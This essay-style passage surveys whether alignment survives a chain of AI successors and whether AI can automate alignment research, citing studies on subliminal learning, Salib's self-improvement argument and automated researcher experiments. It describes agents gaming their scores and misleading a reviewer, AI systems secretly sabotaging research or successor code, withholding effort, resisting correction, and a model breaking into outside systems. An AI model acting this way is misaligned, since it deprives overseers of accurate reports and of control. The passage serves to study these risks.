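| Risk doubles after every ten handovers | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Risk halves after every ten handovers | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| One shared cause makes all handovers succeed or all fail | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Checks cannot detect half of the faults | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Each faulty generation has a one-in-five chance of producing an aligned successor | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The trend in the risk matters most. The risk could rise because, as Chan and colleagues warn, people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how it could also fall, through a "basin" in which models that follow instructions on some tasks build successors that follow them on more. If the risk kept halving, the chain of systems would keep its aims with probability 0.82 however long it ran.

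Whether a fault is permanent matters almost as much. If developers can still correct later generations, a long chain is not much riskier than a short one. Omohundro's argument suggests that a misaligned system would resist correction, and Yudkowsky's implies that correction becomes impossible once it can take over. The bottom row is therefore most plausible early in the chain, while the systems are weak.

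The model also treats alignment as all or nothing, although a system's aims could drift gradually. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that compares the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's outputs from one round of self-improvement to the next. The index can give an early warning, but it could miss a change in goals that doesn't affect outputs in ordinary tests. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), studies have found that alignment can shift over a limited number of updates, but what happens over long sequences is an open question. Nobody therefore knows whether 0.99 is too high or too low.

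### What passes from one model to the next

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested whether such text can carry traits that nobody can see in it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

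Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers took a larger model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10 per cent of ordinary open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

In a chain of successors, people could therefore read all the training data and still miss a fault, as in the table's row on undetectable faults. But the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, because it depends on the two starting with the same or very similar parameters. A company could reduce this risk by training the successor from scratch or by taking its data from an unrelated model, though neither step would stop a misaligned system from sabotaging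 its successor's code.

Good traits also have to carry over, including to situations that the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas almost to zero, although advising someone else is a very different task from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

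These results count against a strong version of Soares's claim, since some alignment training did generalize widely. They also show how a company could fool itself, because the training closest to the test raised the score without making the model behave better elsewhere. The successes may not be typical. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

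Each of these experiments involves a single round of training that people designed. In an intelligence explosion, a model would design the training for its successor, which would then face tasks the earlier model could not do. Good results in one round do not show that systems would stay aligned over many rounds.

### Would a misaligned system hold back?

If aligning a successor is hard for people, it is also hard for a misaligned system that wants its successor to share its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would therefore avoid building a successor it could not align. He uses an AI's "fears" and "reasons" as shorthand for how a capable goal-seeking system would act.

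Salib argues that it may be hard for a system to give its successor the same goal, because developers choose what training rewards, but the system may learn to value something else. Suppose training rewards a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting produces more paper clips and learns to value casting. The successor is then wasting metal by the standard of the first system's goal, and it may be powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering. To pass on its real goal, the first system would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which is a central unsolved problem for human researchers too.

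The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability until someone solved alignment, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. A serious exception, in his view, is a narrow system that is brilliant at improving AI but unaware of its own goals, since it would have no reason to stop.

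Several readers of Salib's shorter version replied that a system could improve itself more safely, for example with faster chips, better tools or copies that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some changes are less risky, but thought those changes were less likely to transform the system's abilities. His answer is weak for a software-driven intelligence explosion, because in the standard models the acceleration comes from running more copies of human-level AI researchers.

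Competition is another problem, because a system that refuses to build its successor may expect a rival company's AI to build one anyway. Salib suggests AIs could coordinate better than people, perhaps by showing each other their code, but concedes that this works only if they can interpret it. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that training for productive research would favour systems that believe their alignment methods are good enough. Another commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they did not expect to control the result. People probably played those AIs, so the exercise mainly shows that the argument can persuade people.

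If a model refused to do the research, developers could also retrain it or use a different one. Retraining might fail if the model behaved well in training and withheld effort elsewhere. Still, by late 2026 the evidence did not favour the prediction of a plateau. When Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, he noted that GPT-4 could already explain the danger. GPT-4's far more capable successors do much of the research at leading companies, and AI progress has sped up. Current models may lack the stable goals that the argument requires, in which case it could still apply to later ones.

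Even if Salib is right, the restraint would last only until the system could align a successor with itself. Salib also suggests that such AIs might secretly stop people from improving AI by adding bugs to their code or spoiling their data. That would slow an intelligence explosion, but developers would already have lost control of their research. An open refusal would be more useful because it would warn developers that the next system might be impossible to align, but they would have to take the warning seriously instead of training the model to stop giving it.

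## Letting AI do the alignment research

An AI system that could align a successor with itself would have much of the knowledge people need to align that successor with human aims. The main hope for keeping alignment in step with an intelligence explosion is therefore that AI can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research.

### From superalignment to the plans of 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The company argued that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so training from human feedback would eventually stop working. The team wanted to build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned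 on purpose, to test whether its methods would detect the misalignment. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it was less than a year old, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, and one source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the promised share. The plan therefore ended before anyone could find out whether it would work.

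OpenAI now wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), lists working with this system on alignment among the company's main goals. But he warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, is more hopeful. In his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

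### What the plan needs

The plan depends on three conditions:

1. For some period, AI is good enough to do useful alignment research but too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. During that period, people can tell good alignment research from bad.
3. The research gets enough time and compute before much more capable systems arrive.

If all three hold, AI could do much of the research needed to keep aims from drifting between one system and its successor.

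### An experiment with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a system more capable than they are.

The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, making some mistakes, and the student had to learn to judge better than its teacher. The score measured how much of the gap between them the student closed:

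gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best result − teacher's result)

The best result is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student's best result is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 70 per cent scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their results and code. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

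People still chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they scored almost three times as high as the humans. This supports the concern that copies of one model lack variety, but also suggests that a little human direction can help.

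The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. At eight hours a day, the two researchers had about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time, and they tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the agents' method works in general.

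On other tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 when the models had to judge solutions to maths problems and 0.47 when they had to judge computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97.

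The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but when they fixed one loophole, the agents found others.

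### Repairing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving in to harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip.

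The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, and the researchers hid one more from them. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

The study also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts.

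Some of the repairs may have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the online version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the retrained models did worse at this in all ten cases, by up to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the study's check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

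One part of the study came closer to what would happen in an intelligence explosion, because a model helped align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65 per cent score.

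The two studies show that current AI can do useful alignment research when a score defines success. They do not show that it can do open-ended research, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed at it. Systems capable enough to be useful may also be dangerous. An early version of Opus 4.6, the model behind the first experiment, had broken into outside systems during a test in January. The plan can still work at that level of danger, but not if the AI researcher is able to take over or to hide sabotage from the people checking its work.

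### Can people check the work?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims.

Their argument starts from a difference between capabilities research and alignment research. A researcher can run a benchmark to find out whether a change made a model more capable. But nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the powerful one. That judgement has no clear standard of success, and experts can all be wrong about it in the same way.

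Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. AI researchers then produce ten reassuring studies, each with a result three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, together they may provide no more evidence than one study. The odds would then be only 3 to 1, leaving a one in four chance of misalignment. Treating the studies as independent would therefore make the conclusion badly overconfident, even if each study could be sound on its own.

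Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes errors that people would not think to look for. For example, when writing a test for hidden aims, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would alert the model being tested. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and they could produce far more work than people have time to read.

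The main reply is that checking an idea is often easier than discovering it. Wen and colleagues found that people could understand and verify their agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. However, the team expects AI's ideas to become harder to verify if training rewards only results. People could also concentrate on the few judgements that matter most, but if AI selects them, people have to trust its selection.

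Developers can also use questions with known answers to train and test AI systems that do research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen, and problems that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot. If a checking method helps non-experts reach the expert's verdict, it might also help experts check work beyond their ability. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges a single disputed point. But existing methods of this kind assume that the answers to small questions are easy to combine, which is not true of the ten studies in the example.

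The reply is convincing for training methods, which people can test on new models and tasks. It is much weaker for deciding whether a new system is safe enough to use, because the only direct test could cause a disaster. AI may therefore produce better alignment methods long before it can give people good reason to trust the resulting systems.

### Poor work that looks good

A misaligned AI doing alignment research could worsen the problem by deliberately making errors that people are unlikely to find. For example, it could leave out a promising experiment, or design a test that its successor would pass even if misaligned.

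Tasks with known answers offer some protection, provided the AI cannot recognize them. Suppose one task in five is a hidden check that always reveals bad work. An AI that spoils 20 tasks at random then has about a 99 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But if it can tell which tasks are checks, it can do those honestly and spoil only the others. The checks must therefore look like real research, and models have already become good at recognizing tests.

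Chen and colleagues had AI examine the records of 1,601 attempts by agents, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The agents in the study were not trying hard to avoid detection, so we cannot infer how well this monitoring would work against agents that were. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on models' written reasoning, partly because models can now do more without writing out their steps.

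### Who gets the AI labour?

Even an honest and capable AI researcher will not help alignment if its company assigns it to other work. The same system can work on alignment or on capabilities, and better capabilities bring in revenue sooner. OpenAI's dissolution of its Superalignment team shows that a public promise to support alignment research may not be enough.

A company or a government could reserve compute for alignment by rule, but the effect would depend on which compute the rule counted. OpenAI's promise referred to the compute it had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it has now is less than 1 per cent of what it will have in three years. A better rule would reserve a share of research compute as it grows and let an outsider check the accounts. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of May 2026, set dated goals for alignment assessments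 and monitoring but did not reserve a share of compute for alignment research.

The rule would also have to define alignment research. Pachocki points out that progress in alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. Training from human feedback, for instance, was both an alignment method and the key to making useful chatbots. A company could therefore meet its quota with work it would have done anyway.

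Restricting capability research does not automatically free compute for alignment either. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra models in August 2026, the compute they used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week, but about 85 per cent of the freed compute went to other models.

### When the two kinds of research speed up differently

Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research four times as fast. One calendar year then contains ten years of capability research at the old pace, but only four years of alignment research. Alignment research falls behind even though it has sped up, because for each year's worth of it there are two and a half years' worth of new capabilities.

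Suppose each new generation of AI needs two years of capability research and two years of alignment research at the old pace. At the new pace, the capability research takes 2.4 months and the alignment research takes six. A company that doesn't wait for the alignment research will have built five generations after a year, but it will have finished the alignment research for only two. If it waits each time, five generations take two and a half years. That is still four times as fast as before, but a rival that doesn't wait will pull ahead.

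Alignment research could easily be slower than capabilities research. By Amdahl's law, it can go at most four times as fast if people keep doing a quarter of the work. To go faster, they would have to hand over more of that work to AI, and much of it is checking. Slow experiments could have a similar effect. At half an hour per attempt, one agent can test up to 96 methods in two days, but it can test only one if the failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for two days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

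The example assumes that alignment was keeping up before AI accelerated research, which is doubtful. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) judged informally that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, accelerating alignment and capability research equally would still leave a gap. To close it, developers would have to speed up alignment research more than capability research, or slow capability research until alignment caught up.
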